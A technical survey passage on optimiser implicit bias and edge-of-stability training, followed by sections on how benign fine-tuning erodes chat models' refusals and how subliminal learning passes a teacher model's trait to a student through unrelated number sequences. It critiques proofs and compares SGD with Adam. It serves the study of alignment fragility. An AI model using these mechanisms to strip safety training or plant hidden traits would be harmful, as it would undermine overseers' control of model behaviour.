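Weight decay stops the weights from growing forever, so a different theorem applies to AdamW. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, prove that if full-batch AdamW converges, it ends at a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising the loss with no weight larger than 1/λ in absolute value, where λ is the weight decay coefficient. If the loss is convex, this point minimises the loss under that limit.

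A gradient that keeps its sign moves a weight by η per step, while decay pulls it back by ηλ|θ|, so the weight reaches its limit where the two cancel, at |θ| = 1/λ. For the example (3, 1) and λ = 0.1, the weights stop at (10, 10), again in the direction with the largest maximum-norm margin.

The table gives the main assumptions behind these results.

| Optimiser | Where it ends up | Main assumptions |
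|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Largest Euclidean margin | Linear classifier, separable data, logistic loss, small enough η; SGD has the same limit at any batch size |
| Adam, full batch, ε = 0 | Largest maximum-norm margin | Linear classifier, separable data, β₁ ≤ β₂, no starting slope of zero, η falls to zero but its sum is infinite |
| Adam, full batch, ε > 0 | Largest Euclidean margin, after a very long time | Linear classifier, separable data; Fan and Szepesvári's timing also needs β₁ ≤ β₂, a small ε and η proportional to 1/t^a with a above ⅓ and at most 1 |
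| Adam, one example per step, ε = 0 | Largest Euclidean margin on the special data above | Linear classifier, separable data, β₁ ≤ β₂, loss goes to zero, η proportional to 1/t^a with a above ⅔ and at most 1 |
| AdamW, full batch, ε = 0 | Constrained stationary point with weights of at most 1/λ | Any smooth loss, β₁ ≤ β₂, η never rises and its sum is infinite, the weights converge |

### Training at the edge of stability

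Gradient descent with learning rate η has a stability limit of 2/η on the sharpness, which is the curvature of the loss in its sharpest direction. Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that full-batch gradient descent on neural networks usually reaches this limit. The sharpness tends to rise while it is below 2/η, which they call progressive sharpening, and then stays at or just above 2/η, a regime they call the edge of stability. In this regime, the loss goes up and down from step to step but keeps falling over longer periods.

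Training a VGG image classifier with steps small enough to approximate gradient flow raised its sharpness from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. Gradient descent with a practical learning rate would never have entered such a sharp region, so a theorem about gradient flow can describe a path that real training doesn't take.

Damian, Nichani and Lee explained how gradient descent stays near the limit of 2/η without diverging. Once the sharpness S exceeds 2/η, the weights oscillate along the sharpest direction with a growing amplitude x, which adds about ½Sx² to the loss. S changes as the weights move in other directions, so this added loss has a gradient, ½x²∇S, and descending it lowers S. When S falls below 2/η, the oscillation dies down and S starts rising again. On a quadratic, S is fixed, so this correction can't happen and gradient descent diverges.

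Adam has a similar limit, but for the preconditioned sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after dividing by √v + ε. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, derive the limit by freezing v, which turns Adam into ordinary momentum on a rescaled loss. It is

(2 + 2β₁) / (η(1 − β₁))

or 38/η at β₁ = 0.9. In their full-batch experiments, real Adam settled near this value too, on several image classifiers. With η = 0.001 the limit is 38,000, so a parameter with a curvature of 100 is stable as long as √v is above about 0.0026.

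Adam can return below the limit without moving to a flatter region. When it crosses the limit, the weights oscillate and the gradients grow, which increases v. A larger v shortens the steps and lowers the preconditioned sharpness, while the ordinary sharpness can keep rising. This happened mainly at low learning rates. At a higher rate, Adam moved to a region where the ordinary sharpness was also lower.

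Fong and Yang (2026) prove in *Adam at the Edge of Stability* that v acts as this kind of feedback on simple quadratics. With one parameter, curvature h and no momentum, each step multiplies the error by 1 − w, where w = ηh/(√v + ε). When w is below 2, the error shrinks, so v decays and w rises; when w is above 2, the reverse happens. If ε is negligible, the two effects balance when θ jumps back and forth between points η/2 on either side of the minimum. With β₁ = 0.9, that distance is η/38. Adam can therefore stay at the edge of stability even on a quadratic, unlike gradient descent.

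Fong and Yang find that, in real networks, the curvature along the direction Adam moves follows the limit more closely than the largest curvature does. They rescale both so that the limit is 2. In a small image classifier trained without momentum, the largest curvature was 3.35, while the curvature along the direction of movement was 2.02. The 2025 paper *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* recommends monitoring the curvature along the gradient to detect an approaching loss spike.

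At the edge of stability, successive full-batch gradients point in nearly opposite directions. Fong and Yang saw this for long stretches in GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) while its loss continued to fall. In their small image classifier, averaging the weights from two successive steps cancelled much of the oscillation and usually gave a lower loss.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues had used the same averaging idea in 2025 to derive central flows, which are smooth paths through the middle of the oscillations. A central flow adds a term to gradient flow for the oscillations' average effect, so it can describe training at the edge of stability, which ordinary gradient flow cannot. Fong and Yang note that the derivation of central flows is partly heuristic, and they prove their own results for Adam's actual steps.

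### What small batches change

Minibatch noise usually keeps sharpness below the full-batch limit. Cohen and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-50 with Adam at three batch sizes. The preconditioned sharpness almost reached the limit of 38/η with the largest batch and stayed lower with the smaller ones. In translation models, it rose early in warmup and then fell as the increasing learning rate lowered the limit.

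For SGD, Andreyev and Beneventano found in 2025 that batch sharpness, rather than the sharpness itself, stays near a limit. Batch sharpness measures curvature along the gradients of individual batches. Fong and Yang have no theory yet for Adam with noisy gradients, and in their experiments the effect of batch size depended on β₁. A proof that needs the sharpness to equal 2/η therefore fails for both small-batch SGD and Adam.

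### Does SGD find flatter solutions that generalise better?

This popular view makes one claim about optimisers and another about flatness. The evidence for the first is fairly good. In 2022, Cohen and colleagues trained image classifiers with full-batch Adam and with momentum gradient descent. Among runs that took about the same number of steps, Adam ended at much sharper solutions. The runs had no batch noise, so it cannot explain the difference. But lower learning rates gave sharper solutions with both optimisers, so momentum gradient descent at a low rate could reach a sharper solution than Adam at a high one.

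The link between flatness and generalisation is much weaker. Sharpness depends on the units of the weights, as rescaling x in the earlier quadratic showed, and many networks can be rescaled in a similar way. If two layers have a ReLU activation between them, which sets negative values to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, multiplying the first layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the second layer's weights by 10 changes the sharpness but not the network's outputs.

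With cross-entropy loss, Cohen and colleagues saw sharpness drop late in training because the loss curves less when the classifier scores the correct answer far above the others. They explicitly make no claim that sharpness is connected to generalisation.

Some results fit the popular claim. In the 2022 experiments, Adam with a higher learning rate or a higher β₂ found flatter solutions and generalised better. But those settings also change the path of training, so flatness may not be why they generalised better. The margin results also give no general reason to prefer one optimiser. Fan and Szepesvári show that Adam's late move towards the Euclidean margin can improve or worsen accuracy on new examples, depending on the data. Comparing the candidates on held-out data is more reliable than choosing SGD for its supposed flatness.

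### A few hundred steps from the start

The margin theorems describe weights that have grown so large that their starting values no longer matter, but in fine-tuning the starting values usually dominate. For example, a classifier that starts with weights (2, 6) and trains on the positive example (3, 1) already has a score of 12 and a loss of about 0.000006. Gradient descent with η = 0.1 would need about 3.6 billion steps to reach (5, 7), which still points well away from (3, 1).

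AdamW's limit on weight size is just as far out of reach. With learning rate η = 10⁻⁵ and weight decay λ = 0.1, a weight that moves by η at each of 478 steps travels less than 0.005, while the limit is 10. The theorems also assume that the learning rates sum to infinity, which is impossible in a run of fixed length.

The margin results are most relevant when a pretrained network is frozen and only a linear classifier is trained on its outputs for many epochs. If the data are separable, this setup matches the theorems' assumptions, and the choice of optimiser may affect the classifier's direction. It is less certain that the results apply when a whole network is trained repeatedly on a small dataset until it fits perfectly, because the network is not linear.

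It is harder to say whether fine-tuning reaches the edge of stability, because none of these experiments fine-tuned a pretrained network. At η = 10⁻⁵, Fong and Yang's small image classifier reached the edge only after 2,100 full-batch steps, more than many fine-tuning runs take. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) reports that sharpness rises less with small datasets and small batches, both of which are common in fine-tuning.

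Lowering the learning rate from 8 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining to 10⁻⁵ in fine-tuning also raises Adam's limit on preconditioned sharpness from 47,500 to 3.8 million. But a pretrained network may already be sharp, because pretraining schedules lower the learning rate towards the end, which allows sharpness to rise. The new task also produces a new v, and small gradients make the preconditioned sharpness larger.

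To apply an edge-of-stability result to a particular run, one can estimate v from a few dozen batches at the pretrained weights, find the largest eigenvalue of the preconditioned Hessian, and compare it with the stability limit, 38/η. Power iteration finds this eigenvalue without computing the whole Hessian. It repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix, and backpropagation can compute each product. Repeating the measurement during the run shows whether training approaches the limit before it ends.

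## Two safety results that rest on gradient descent

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data, such as arithmetic problems, can make it more likely to answer harmful requests. Fine-tuning it on number sequences written by another model can give it that model's preference for a particular animal. Researchers have explained both effects with proofs about gradient descent. The conclusion of the first proof changes when Adam's rescaling is included. Several groups have compared optimisers directly for the second effect, and their results conflict.

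### Why harmless training should be safe

A model's refusals seem to depend on a small part of its weights. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which removing a particular 3% of the weights destroyed a model's safety training, while removing a random 3% did almost nothing. Springer and colleagues try to explain why training on arithmetic often affects the weights that matter for refusals. It should miss them, because in a space with billions of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any small set of directions.

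They measure safety as the average log-probability of the desired responses, such as refusals, and assume that the model starts with exactly the right probabilities. Any change Δθ can then only reduce safety, and for a small change the reduction is approximately

½ΔθᵀFΔθ

This has the same form as the earlier estimate of forgetting, with F acting as the curvature of safety. F is the Fisher information matrix. Each of its entries is the product of two slopes of the log-probability, averaged over responses the model would give. The eigenvectors of F with the largest eigenvalues are the safety-sensitive directions, along which a small move damages safety the most.

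### Three conditions and the t⁴ law

Springer and colleagues call their three conditions the Alignment Instability Condition:

- Safety depends on few directions. A small number of eigenvalues of F are at least λ, and all the others add up to no more than a small number ε.
- The fine-tuning gradient g starts almost perpendicular to those directions, so ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε, where P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along them.
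- The curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path towards them. Formally, ‖F^½PHg‖ ≥ γ, where H is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss and γ is a positive number.

Under gradient flow, the weights move with velocity −g. The gradient changes as they move, which gives them an acceleration of Hg. After a short time t (steps times learning rate), the weights have moved by

θ(t) − θ* = −tg + (t²/2)Hg + O(t³)

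where θ* is the starting point and O(t³) stands for terms that shrink at least as fast as t³. The first term hardly moves the weights along the sensitive directions, because of the second condition. The second term does, so the distance along them grows as t². Safety falls with the square of that distance, so the damage grows as t⁴.

A network with two parameters shows the effect. Suppose the fine-tuning loss is y + 2xy, training starts at x = y = 0, and safety depends only on x, with a curvature of 100. The first gradient is (0, 1), so training moves only y at first. As y falls, the slope along x, which is 2y, becomes negative, and x begins to rise. After time t, y is about −t and x is about t², so the damage, ½ × 100 × x², is about 50t⁴. Doubling the training time from t = 0.1 to t = 0.2 therefore increases the damage sixteenfold, from 0.005 to 0.08.

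Damage that grows this way is hard to notice at first and then rises quickly. Springer and colleagues use this to explain why safety seems to fail suddenly. They also use the law to criticise defences that find the sensitive directions once, before training, and remove them from the gradient. Such a defence satisfies the second condition but does nothing about the third.

### Gaps in the proof

The formula ½ΔθᵀFΔθ has an error of order ‖Δθ‖³. The weights as a whole have moved a distance proportional to t, so the error can be of order t³. For small t, this is larger than the t⁴ term the proof is meant to establish.

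This gap can change the conclusion. In the example, suppose safety depends on x − y² instead of x. All three conditions still hold with the same constants, because the two have the same slopes at the starting point. But x − y² is about t² − t² = 0, so the t⁴ damage disappears. Springer and colleagues describe the loss of safety under their conditions as inevitable, but this is a counterexample.

If Fg is exactly zero, it is still reasonable to expect the damage to grow as t⁴. The t² term is then zero, and damage that starts at zero and can never be negative can't have a t³ term without a t² term, so the first term that can appear is t⁴. If the gradient is only nearly perpendicular, the small remaining overlap matters most at the beginning. In the example, an overlap of 0.01 would move x by 0.01t, which is more than t² until t reaches 0.01, and until then the damage grows as t².

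The sensitive directions may also rotate as the weights change. Springer and colleagues treat this rotation as a minor correction, but in their bound it grows as t², as does the drift it is subtracted from. The law holds only if the curvature effect outweighs the rotation.

### The same expansion with a preconditioner

Springer and colleagues derive their law only for gradient flow. The version for Adam below is a deduction from their argument, and they do not report it.

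With a fixed diagonal preconditioner D, which describes Adam without momentum if v hardly changes, the velocity is −Dg and the acceleration is DHDg, so

θ(t) − θ* = −tDg + (t²/2)DHDg + O(t³)

The second condition makes g nearly perpendicular to the sensitive directions, but the weights now move along Dg. For example, the gradient (3, 1) is perpendicular to the sensitive direction (1, −3), because 3 × 1 + 1 × (−3) = 0. Sign descent replaces the gradient with (1, 1), whose dot product with (1, −3) is −2. The weights therefore start moving along the sensitive direction at once, and the damage begins as

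½t² gᵀDFDg

With a curvature of 100 along the sensitive direction, this is 20t². At t = 0.01 it is 0.002, compared with 0.0000005 in the earlier example, where it was 50t⁴. Curvature plays no part in this early damage, so a gradient that passes Springer and colleagues' first-order test can be unsafe under Adam from the first step.

Rescaling can also reduce early damage. If the sensitive direction is (1, −1), the gradient (3, 1) has a component along it, so gradient descent causes damage early on. Sign descent avoids this because it replaces the gradient with (1, 1), which is orthogonal to the sensitive direction. As with forgetting, neither rule is safer in general.

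A fixed D leaves a perpendicular gradient perpendicular if all the parameters in the sensitive direction have the same factor, or if there is only one such parameter, as in the first example, where safety depends only on x. Adam's factors change from step to step, and in that example Adam does more damage than any fixed D would. The slope along x is zero on the first step and only −2η on the second, but Adam divides the slope by its own recent size and moves x by about 0.74η. With sign descent, x rises by η on every step after the first. At η = 0.001, x reaches 0.099 after 100 steps, compared with 0.0099 for gradient descent, and the damage is about 0.49 instead of 0.005. Because x grows in proportion to t instead of t², the damage again grows as t².

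The argument from high dimensions is also weaker for Adam. Springer and colleagues calculate that a step of length s in a random direction reduces safety by s²Tr(F)/(2n) on average, where n is the number of parameters and Tr(F) is the sum of F's eigenvalues. For a fixed s, this reduction is negligible when n is large. But Adam's first step has length η√n, so n cancels and the reduction is ½η²Tr(F). A larger model is therefore no safer at the same learning rate unless its Tr(F) is smaller.

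LoRA changes the calculation even without Adam. If B in the LoRA update BA starts at zero, one step of gradient descent on B changes the full weight matrix by −ηGAᵀA, up to a constant factor, where G is the gradient for that matrix. AᵀA acts as a preconditioner that keeps only the input directions present in A, so the weight change can have a component along a sensitive direction even when G is perpendicular to it.

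The t⁴ law can hold for a fixed D if the conditions use Dg and DHDg in place of g and Hg, though the proof would have the same gaps. One can check the second condition for a real run by computing the optimiser's first few updates without applying them to the model, and measuring how far they point along the leading eigenvectors of F. A defence that removes sensitive directions should also act on the finished update, because Adam's rescaling can put those directions back if they are removed from the gradient. In the example, a defence that acts on the gradient would leave (3, 1) unchanged, and Adam would still move along (1, 1). Removing the sensitive part of (1, 1) afterwards leaves (1.2, 0.4), which is perpendicular to (1, −3) again.

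### What the experiments tested

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B, on seven datasets. A third model then rated their answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. The table gives average ratings for six of the datasets.

| Training data | Qwen, LoRA | Qwen, full | Llama, LoRA | Llama, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
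| Summaries of dialogues | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 random instructions | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 arithmetic problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 100 instructions chosen to break safety | 3.15 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.70 |
| 100 examples of bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| 100 openly harmful answers | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

Harmless data clearly made Qwen less safe, while Llama with LoRA was unaffected by the summaries and the arithmetic problems.

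To test the first condition, they estimated F separately for each weight matrix from 100 safe answers, after compressing each gradient to 4,096 numbers. A few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest, which supports the condition. But part of this pattern would appear for any network, because a matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues out of 4,096. The support therefore comes only from how fast the eigenvalues fall within those 100.

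They also calculated an overlap score, ΔWᵀFΔW, from each matrix's total change during fine-tuning. With full fine-tuning, bad advice and openly harmful data had higher scores than the benign datasets. The instructions chosen to break safety did not have unusually high scores, although they did about as much harm as bad medical advice. The scores also didn't match the harm from the arithmetic problems, which belong to the low-scoring benign group but raised Qwen's rating to 3.42. Under LoRA, the scores did not clearly track harm. Springer and colleagues suspect that LoRA introduces new dominant directions, which makes an F measured before training less relevant.

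None of these measurements tests the t⁴ law, which concerns growth over time. The overlap score uses only the weights before and after training, and the researchers did not measure the curvature term Hg because it required too much computation.

The paper lists learning rates of 10⁻⁴ for Qwen and 5 × 10⁻⁵ for Llama, but does not name the optimiser. Full fine-tuning on 100 examples takes only 25 updates, with two examples per batch, two batches per update and one epoch. The learning rates are typical of AdamW, and are so low that plain SGD would probably have changed the models very little in so few updates. If the optimiser was AdamW, the harm in the table arose under an update rule that the proof does not cover.

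One could test the t⁴ law by saving the model after every step and plotting the drop in the log-probability of safe answers. Doubling the number of steps should multiply the drop by about 16 under the law, and by about 4 if the update overlaps with sensitive directions from the start. Running both SGD and AdamW, each with its own learning rate, would show whether the optimiser changes the exponent. Springer and colleagues cite work by He, Xia and Henderson in which refusals dropped sharply within five gradient steps. Early overlap explains such a drop more easily than the t⁴ law, whose effect is smallest at the beginning, but the law could also produce it if γ were large enough.

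### A rival explanation based on routing

Guo, Chen and colleagues propose a different account in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (September 2026). They argue that after benign fine-tuning, a model still recognises harmful requests but no longer turns that recognition into a refusal. They call the lost connection "safety routing" and place it in the last layers.

In the experiments, aligned models that had answered almost no harmful requests answered up to 85.7% of them after training on 100 benign examples. The damage was similar whether the examples were those whose gradients conflicted most with safety, those whose gradients conflicted least, or a random selection. This is evidence against the idea that a few conflicting examples cause the damage.

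They then looked for the change inside the network. In the last layer's final fully connected matrix, the largest eigenvalue of the safety Fisher matrix rose 11.2-fold, while the corresponding eigenvalue for science questions rose only 1.2-fold. A signal favouring refusal still grew through the layers, but a signal favouring compliance now overtook it. Swapping internal activations between the safe and damaged models showed that the final layers had the largest effect on which signal was stronger. A few safety examples were enough to bring refusals back, and starting the answer with a fixed refusal-style phrase halved the rate of harmful answers without any training.

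In both accounts, safety depends on few directions. Both could be partly right, because one describes how the weights reach a sensitive region and the other describes what breaks there. But Springer and colleagues' simplest argument keeps F fixed, whereas Guo and colleagues found that safety training had made most layers about a hundred times flatter and that benign fine-tuning made the last layers sharp again. If F grows elevenfold in an important layer during the run, the damage can accelerate even when the distance along the sensitive directions grows steadily, so a sudden failure would not be evidence for t⁴.

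Guo and colleagues base their account on measurements of trained models, so it does not depend on a particular update rule as the t⁴ law does. The optimiser could still affect how much the last layers change. LoRA and a training method that favours flatter solutions both delayed the collapse, but gave less protection as the amount of fine-tuning data grew.

### Subliminal learning and its one-step theorem

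In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's outputs that are unrelated to that trait. Weckbecker and colleagues used this effect to test data attribution. In the best-known version, a language model instructed to love cats writes number sequences. A filter removes everything but the numbers, and a fresh copy of the same model trained on them also develops a preference for cats.

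Cloud and colleagues also proved that, under suitable conditions, gradient descent on the teacher's outputs "moves a same-initialization student in a direction aligned with the teacher", as Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) put it in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li and colleagues derive a related one-step result for a digit classifier. The student is trained only on random noise and the teacher's auxiliary outputs, which play no part in classifying digits.

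The core of the argument is short. Teacher and student start from the same weights, and one gradient step on the teacher's own task changes its weights by Δ. The student then learns to match the teacher's outputs on unrelated inputs. Let J be the matrix of slopes of those outputs with respect to the weights. For a small Δ, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. With squared error as the loss, the student's gradient is −JᵀJΔ, so its step is ηJᵀJΔ. The dot product of this step with the teacher's change is

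η Δ·JᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²

which cannot be negative. Because Δ points down the slope of the teacher's loss, the student's step cannot raise that loss to first order, and usually lowers it, even though the student has never seen the teacher's task.

An Adam-like student takes the step ηDJᵀJΔ instead, and the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose there is one output with slopes (10, 1), and the teacher's change is (1, −2). The outputs differ by 10 − 2 = 8. Gradient descent moves the student by 8η × (10, 1), whose dot product with (1, −2) is 64η. Sign descent moves it by η × (1, 1), whose dot product with (1, −2) is −η, so the student moves slightly away from the teacher.

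Part of the guarantee holds again if the teacher and student use the same fixed D. The two factors of D then cancel in the calculation of the teacher's loss, so the student's step again cannot raise that loss to first order. But Adam computes its factors from each run's gradients, and the teacher and student train on different data, so they are unlikely to have the same D.

The theorem has other limits unrelated to the optimiser. Li and colleagues point out that a single teacher step does not describe the long runs used in practice. In many language model experiments, the teacher has the student's original weights and is given an instruction, so there is no weight change Δ for the student to follow.

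Transfer can also occur when the two models start from different weights. Tang and colleagues trained students, under many settings, on number sequences from teachers with a preference for an animal. They counted a run as successful if the student's preference exceeded that of every control student, trained on sequences from a model without the added preference. When the teacher and student were the same pretrained model, 97% of runs succeeded. When the models differed in both their initial weights and the order of their pretraining data, 19% still succeeded, far more than chance would produce. The typical increase among successful runs was 0.8 percentage points with these different models, compared with 35.3 with the same model. Shared initial weights evidently help a great deal, but the theorem does not explain transfer without them.

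### Does subliminal learning need an adaptive optimiser?

In small networks that classify digits, Cloud and colleagues saw SGD transfer traits after a single step. But Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that SGD failed to transfer them in a language model, even though the theorem covers gradient descent and might therefore suggest that SGD would be more reliable than Adam.

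They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with rank-8 LoRA on 10,000 number sequences. With AdamW at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the student named cats as its favourite animal 67.7% of the time, up from 2.0%. With plain SGD, the preference did not transfer. The two optimisers ended with very different training losses at a shared learning rate, so the researchers adjusted the rate until the final losses were similar, but the preference still did not transfer with SGD.

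Their explanation uses a steering vector, a fixed vector that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal activations. The instruction to love cats acts much like such a vector, and the student learns a similar one from the teacher's numbers. The gradient contains a small, consistent component in this direction. But a few LoRA weights have far larger gradients than the others and dominate SGD's steps, whereas Adam scales down the updates to those weights. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees the direction of any first-order effect but not that the effect is large enough to notice.

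One of their tests suggests that SGD struggles because of a few oversized gradients rather than a general need for adaptive scaling. They froze the 10% of weights to which Adam had given the smallest factors, which are the ones with the largest gradients, and gave all the others the same constant factor. The preference still transferred. Apart from the frozen weights, this is ordinary SGD with a single learning rate, so most of the weights did not need individual scaling.

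Also in June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that SGD and Muon transferred preferences about as well as AdamW on the same Qwen model, with similar training losses. Blank and colleagues could not reproduce the SGD result using Nief and colleagues' setting.

In October, Tang and colleagues added evidence from Pythia-160M, a much smaller model without chat training. The preference also transferred with plain SGD, but SGD needed a much higher learning rate than Adam. They saw transfer with SGD even when they trained all the weights. Neither of the other groups had achieved transfer on larger models by training all the weights, with any optimiser.

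| | Blank and colleagues | Nief and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in the SGD test | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Pythia-160M |
| Teacher | Same model with an instruction | Same model with an instruction | Model fine-tuned to prefer an animal |
| Student's data | 10,000 number sequences, 2 epochs | 10,000 number sequences, 3 epochs | 10,000 number sequences, varying numbers of epochs |
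| AdamW learning rate | 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | Much lower than SGD's |
| SGD learning rate | Adjusted to match Adam's final loss; value not reported | Not reported | Much higher than Adam's |
| SGD with LoRA | No transfer | Similar to AdamW | Transfer |
| Full fine-tuning | No transfer on three models | No transfer | Transfer with SGD |

### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The learning rate is the most obvious possible explanation. Rank-8 LoRA trains about 20 million parameters in this Qwen model. If the gradient has a length of 1, SGD would therefore need a learning rate of about 0.45, or 4,500 times AdamW's rate, to match the length of AdamW's first step at 10⁻⁴.

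LoRA's scaling makes SGD's learning rate even harder to compare between papers. LoRA implementations multiply the product BA by a constant, which was 4 in Blank and colleagues' main setup and 1 in Nief and colleagues'. Under SGD, this constant scales both the gradient and the effect of each update on the model, so the same learning rate changes the model 16 times as much on the first step in Blank and colleagues' setup. Under Adam, the difference is only fourfold.

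Blank and colleagues' adjusted runs partly answer this objection, because they show that students trained with SGD learned to predict the sequences about as well as those trained with Adam. But students with similar losses may have learned different things, since a student can lower its loss by learning the format and common numbers without learning the trait. In one of Blank and colleagues' measurements, the original model's loss on the teacher's sequences was 0.727 per token, and adding the cat instruction lowered it by only 0.141. A sweep that records both the loss and the preference at each SGD learning rate would be more informative than one matched run.

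The data could also matter. Nief and colleagues found that the random seed used to generate the number sequences affected transfer much more than the training seed. Two groups with identical settings could therefore get different results if their teacher models generated different sequences, so results from a single dataset are weak evidence about an optimiser.

Transfer was also sensitive to LoRA rank and the system prompt. In Nief and colleagues' experiments with AdamW, the preference for cats reached 39.0% at LoRA rank 8 but only 10.6% at rank 64, close to the original model's 9.5%. When they trained the rank-8 student with Qwen's default system prompt and tested it with an empty one, the figure fell to 2.6%. The original models' rates differ between the two papers, at 2.0% and 9.5%, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

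Pythia may be an easier case for SGD. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only their overall frequencies, and Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference. Students in OLMo-1B, a larger model, acquired only 5% to 36%. Earlier studies of instruction-tuned models, including Qwen, found that shuffling the numbers between answers removed most of the effect. A preference carried by the frequencies of the numbers may depend less on Adam than one carried by their order, though nobody has tested this. This explanation also wouldn't account for Nief and colleagues' success on Qwen.

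The results for full fine-tuning are just as unsettled. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a by-product of LoRA, but Tang and colleagues' SGD result shows that it can occur without LoRA in at least one small model. The studies differ in model size, kind of teacher and learning rate, so any of these could explain the disagreement. Lawrence Feng argued in a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong that the effect occurs at every LoRA rank with the right learning rate and enough data, which suggests that some reported failures were due to poor tuning.

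Tang and colleagues' result is enough to reject the general claim that subliminal learning in language models needs an adaptive optimiser. For Qwen2.5-7B, there is one positive and one negative report, and none of the differences above explains why Blank and colleagues failed even with Tang and colleagues' setting. The two groups could narrow this down by exchanging their number sequences and exact SGD learning rates, then training on both datasets with several seeds. If SGD works on one dataset but not the other at every rate, the difference in results comes from the sequences. If it works on both only within a narrow range of rates, Blank and colleagues probably missed that range.
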